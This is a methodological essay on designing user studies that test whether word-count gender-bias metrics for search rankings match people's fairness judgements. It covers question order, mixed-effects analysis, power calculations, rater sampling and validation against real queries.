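*Assessing Viewpoint Diversity in Search Results Using Ranking Fairness Metrics* (2020) built lists in this way. It generated artificial rankings with different degrees of bias and found that existing metrics could distinguish them. Because this was a simulation, it showed how the metrics behave but not whether people agree with them.

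A separate group of people, rather than the researchers, should check that the stereotyped passages seem stereotyped and the others do not. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, asked 80 people in the United States which of 80 everyday objects they associated with women or men. Only 13 of the objects were called stereotypes by more than half of the people asked about them. Nobody chose "keyboard", although earlier research had treated a model's tendency to see keyboards in photos of men as a stereotype.

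The four lists also need to be equally relevant. Schumacher, Sikdar and colleagues (2023) call this "uniform relevance" in *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings* and use it to test metrics, because relevance then cannot justify placing one group higher. They acknowledge that it rarely holds in practice. In a user study, the passages could give the same advice in all four lists, and separate raters could judge their relevance beforehand. Researchers would then rewrite or drop any query whose lists differed noticeably in relevance.

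A fifth list could alternate between passages about men and passages about women, a mix that NFaiRR scores 0 and TExFAIR scores highly. People's fairness ratings of this list would help show which metric is closer to human judgement of mixed results.

Other participants would rate the same passages one at a time, because NFaiRR calculates a list's score from separate passage scores. Suppose people rate each of ten passages about male managers 2.8 out of 3 for fairness, but rate the whole list 1.5. Any weighted average of ten 2.8s is 2.8, so a metric that averages passage scores could not match both judgements.

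### Separate questions, in a careful order

In the workshops described in *All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026), participants most often named relevance when asked what mattered to them in ranked results, and they treated lack of bias as a basic expectation. But they used "biased" to mean several things, including favouring one region or political side. Asking "Are these results biased?" could therefore get answers that have nothing to do with gender.

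For each list, the proposed study would ask four questions in this order:

1. How useful are these results, from 0 to 3?
2. What, if anything, stood out about them?
3. How fairly do these results treat women and men, from 0 to 3?
4. Roughly how many of the ten passages were mainly about women, and how many about men?

People would answer the first two questions about the first list before anyone had mentioned gender, so their comments would show what they notice unprompted. On later lists they would be looking for gender, and their answers would show only what they can notice when prompted. The estimates would help distinguish people who missed a skew from people who saw it and accepted it.

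The fairness question is about the results because a word count doesn't measure how the search engine produced them. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) distinguishes overall fairness from procedural fairness (whether the process seems fair) and informational fairness (whether people feel they know enough about it). Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, suggest that people judge a system against their own, often incomplete, idea of how it works. Someone who thinks a search engine reflects the workforce may accept a list of male managers that another person blames on the company. Asking participants at the end how they think the engine chose the results could help explain such differences.

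### Why the analysis needs both rater and query effects

Some raters are stricter than others, and some react more strongly to one-sided wording. Reactions also vary by query, since people might object to an all-male list about managers but not to one about prostate cancer. If researchers want to draw conclusions about other people and other queries, their analysis has to treat both the raters and the queries as samples.

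A mixed-effects model estimates the average effects of word balance and stereotypes while allowing those effects to vary between raters and between queries. *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?* (Brysbaert and Debeer, 2025) explains how to fit such models to designs with two factors of two levels each, like this one.

Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, give formulas for the uncertainty in these designs. A simplified version for the average effect of word balance is

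$$SE^2=\frac{s_R^2}{R}+\frac{s_Q^2}{Q}+\frac{4\sigma^2}{N}$$

where SE is the standard error, R is the number of raters, Q the number of queries and N the total number of ratings. The effect varies between raters with a standard deviation of $s_R$ and between queries with a standard deviation of $s_Q$, and σ is the remaining noise in a single rating.

Ignoring the query term can produce false findings. Suppose 200 people rate an even and a one-sided list for each of six queries, with $s_R$ and $s_Q$ both 0.3 and σ 0.7, and that wording makes no difference on average across all the queries the researchers could have chosen. The full standard error is 0.128, but the estimate from a model with only rater effects would be 0.036. The difference would then be statistically significant in that model about 58% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

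Adding raters doesn't make up for having too few queries. If the true average effect is 0.2, a study with six queries has only about a one in four chance of detecting it, even with unlimited raters. It would need about 20 queries to have an 80% chance. Researchers often use too few stimuli, the items that participants respond to. Judd and colleagues cite a review of one area of psychology in which studies averaged 80 participants but only 12 stimuli.

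### How many raters and queries

The simplest calculation concerns two separate groups who each rate one version of a single document. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ at the 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n=\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

raters, where σ is now the standard deviation of the ratings within a group. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, which statisticians call power. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, describe 80% as a compromise between certainty and cost.

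Krieg and colleagues had 50 people rate each version of a document for relevance from 0 to 3, and most of the standard deviations were near 0.8. With that value, the formula gives these numbers:

| Difference to detect | Raters needed per group |
|---|---|
| 0.45 | 50 |
| 0.34, the largest gap between versions of a relevant document | 87 |
| 0.20 | about 250 |
| 0.13, the average advantage of relevant documents that matched the stereotype | about 590 |

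Their experiment was therefore too small to reliably detect even the largest gap it found between two versions of a relevant document. Fairness ratings may vary more than relevance ratings, which would raise all these numbers.

The proposed study could reasonably start with 48 queries and 240 raters. Each rater would see 12 lists, three of each kind, with a different query for each list, so that nobody could guess the purpose from seeing two versions of the same list. This would give 2,880 ratings, or 15 for each of the 192 lists.

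With the same assumed values as before, the standard error for word balance would be 0.054, and the study would have 80% power to detect an average difference of about 0.15. Doubling the number of raters, and therefore ratings, would lower the detectable difference only to 0.137. Spreading the original number of ratings over 96 queries would lower it to 0.125. Writing more lists takes work, but would improve the study more than recruiting more raters.

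Spontaneous noticing needs a separate power calculation because only each rater's first list counts. About 120 raters would see an even list first, and about 120 would see a one-sided list first. That is enough to detect a rise from 20% to 36% in the share who mention gender, but probably not a rise of five percentage points.

Testing whether one difference is larger than another takes about four times as many ratings as detecting a single difference of the same size. A study would need this larger sample to find out whether one-sided wording matters more when a list also contains stereotypes, or whether it matters more to women than to men.

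Common designs for rating generated text fall well short of this. According to *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), a study with three workers rating 100 items typically has too little power to detect a difference smaller than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, which would be 0.6 on the scale from 0 to 3. In simulations for *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021), power also dropped sharply when a few people did all the rating, even with the same total number of ratings.

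These formulas give only a first estimate. Brysbaert and Stevens found that simulations based on a large reaction-time experiment gave lower power than a standard formula. Researchers could run a small pilot, estimate how much raters and queries vary, and then simulate studies of different sizes. *Estimating power in (generalized) linear mixed models* (Kumle, Võ and Draschkow, 2021) shows how to do this, including how to choose the number of stimuli.

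The steps on a rating scale may not be equal, since moving from 0 to 1 may mean more to people than moving from 2 to 3. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, cites evidence that treating the steps as equal lowers statistical power further, and that 68 of 85 recent papers did so. A model for ordered categories would avoid this problem.

### Whom to ask and how to report disagreement

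The study should include enough raters from each group portrayed in the results to report that group's views separately. For the lists about managers, half of the raters could be women and half men. If 1% of the people who sign up are non-binary, a sample of 240 would include only two or three, so researchers would need to recruit non-binary people specifically.

A study should report results for women and men separately, because an average over everyone would hide differences like those in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Participants saw made-up image search pages with different kinds of errors, such as a photo of a woman without an oven in the results for "oven". Participants, especially women, found errors that reinforced stereotypes more harmful than other errors. But when the errors involved items such as cosmetics, men tended to find errors that linked the items to men more harmful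 than errors that linked them to women.

An average can hide disagreement within a group, just as a majority vote can. An even split between ratings of 1 and 2 has the same average as an even split between 0 and 3. Researchers should therefore publish the individual ratings and report the share of people who chose each rating.

Disagreement among raters also limits how well any metric can match their ratings. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a study from another field, found a kappa of only 0.17 between human labellers and concluded that it could not validate any judge against such labels. Averaging over many people reduces this problem but does not remove it. Suppose the lists' true average ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3, and individual ratings of the same list have a standard deviation of 0.75. With 15 ratings per list, about 71% of the variance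 in the observed averages would come from true differences between lists, so even a perfect metric would have a correlation of only 0.84 with the observed averages.

More raters per list would raise that limit, and researchers may need more than they expect. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) estimated how many raters a reliable comparison needs. For DICES, a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, the best number rose from 40 to 100 when the analysis tracked each rater's behaviour across items.

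### Predicting judgements on new queries

The artificial lists can show what causes people to call a ranking unfair, but not how well a metric works on real search results. By design, they break the link between wording and stereotypes, and a word count may rely on that link in practice. To test how well a metric predicts people's judgements, researchers would also need a set of real lists from several rankers.

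The queries should be new as well. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* argues that a replication should use new stimuli as well as new participants, because the original result may depend on peculiarities of the original stimuli. For a bias metric, researchers could first fix the word list, threshold and position discount, then collect queries that nobody had used to choose those settings.

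A study should also compare the metric with a simpler measure. *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics* (Raj and Ekstrand, 2020) describes the simplest measure of a ranking's fairness as the share of items from each group, ignoring their positions. For search results, this could be the gap between the number of passages that mostly mention men and the number that mostly mention women. If NFaiRR or TExFAIR predicts fairness ratings no better than this gap, its position discount and other refinements add nothing useful for this purpose.

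Two measures can each correlate well with the ratings and still contain nearly the same information. If their correlations with the ratings are $r_1$ and $r_2$, and their correlation with each other is $r_{12}$, the share of variation that they explain together is

$$R^2=\frac{r_1^2+r_2^2-2r_1r_2r_{12}}{1-r_{12}^2}$$

Suppose TExFAIR correlates with fairness ratings at 0.50, the simple gap correlates with them at 0.45, and the two measures correlate with each other at 0.85 (ignoring signs, since a high TExFAIR means a small gap). The gap alone explains 20% of the variation in ratings, and both together explain 25%. TExFAIR therefore adds five percentage points, although it explains 25% on its own. Researchers should calculate this improvement on the new queries, because adding a measure never reduces R² on the data used to fit the model.

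### Testing whether re-ranking reduces harm

Even good predictions would not show that anyone benefits when a search engine uses the metric. Delobelle and colleagues point out that using a bias measure to guide decisions assumes that some intervention can meaningfully reduce the bias it measures. Researchers can test this by changing the rankings and observing what people do.

In *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020) asked 1,079 people to act as employers and choose four of ten workers from TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. Each list had seven men and three women, either in the website's order, in random order, or in an order that gave women a fairer share of the top places. In other versions, the men were presented as women and the women as men.

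The fairer order generally led people to choose more workers from the under-represented group. But it helped less for jobs where employers persistently preferred one gender, and it did not help when they already chose women and men at equal rates. The effect of a better fairness score can therefore depend on employers' existing preferences.

A similar experiment could show each person search results in their original order, re-ranked with NFaiRR, or re-ranked with the simpler measure. Effects on beliefs would probably be small. Based on Kay and colleagues' image-search study, raising the share of women in the results from 30% to 50% would change people's estimates of women's share of an occupation by about 1.4 percentage points. If those estimates varied by 10 points for other reasons, the experiment would need about 800 people per group to detect the change.

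### Perceived fairness as one kind of evidence

The main objection to this research is that a ranking can seem fair without being fair. People can miss a harmful skew or accept it because it matches what they expect. A search engine optimized only for their ratings might learn to show stereotypes they are comfortable with.

Wang and colleagues' findings imply that reducing the errors that felt most harmful to men would mean avoiding photos of men in results for cosmetics, while giving less weight to the same errors with women. This would reinforce the idea that cosmetics are only for women. They conclude that harm "cannot be the sole guide" to making systems fairer.

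Conversely, errors that reinforced stereotypes felt harmful to participants but had little immediate effect on their beliefs, attitudes or behaviour. Feeling demeaned is itself a harm, even without those other effects, and people's own reports are the most direct evidence of it.

Lindermayr and colleagues argue that a fair system should both meet formal criteria and seem fair to the people it affects. They are right that a formal score can't replace people's judgements, but requiring both gives too much power to users who prefer a stereotyped ranking. It seems better to use ratings to find out whether people feel that results treat them unfairly, experiments to test whether results change beliefs or hiring choices, and audits to identify which groups the results leave out.

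Some evidence about bias measures comes from social statistics rather than from asking people. Bommasani and Liang compared gender bias in word embeddings from each decade of the twentieth century with the gender make-up of American occupations at the time. Their own measure had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the employment data, while another published measure had −0.65. Such a comparison can show that a measure tracks something real in society, but not that a particular text is unfair.

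### What would vindicate a word count

The four artificial lists could produce several patterns of fairness ratings. The averages below are invented, on a scale where 3 is completely fair.

| Pattern | Even, no stereotype | Even, stereotype | One-sided, no stereotype | One-sided, stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People respond mainly to word balance | 2.4 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| People respond mainly to stereotypes | 2.4 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
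| One-sided wording matters mostly alongside stereotypes | 2.4 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 1.1 |

The pattern in the top row would most clearly support a word count. In that row, one-sided wording lowers the ratings by 0.8 whether or not a list contains stereotypes, while stereotypes lower them by only 0.2. If the metric also predicted ratings on new queries better than the simple gap did, and this held for both women and men, researchers could reasonably use it as a quick estimate of perceived fairness for similar searches. Before collecting any ratings, they should write down the smallest effect and the smallest improvement in prediction that would satisfy them.

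Even if people responded mainly to stereotypes, a word count could predict their judgements of real rankings, as long as stereotyped rankings also tended to have one-sided wording. Researchers could then use the count to find rankings for people to check. But it would be a poor training target, because a ranker could learn to balance the words and leave the stereotypes in place. After such training, researchers would need new ratings to see whether the count still predicted people's judgements.
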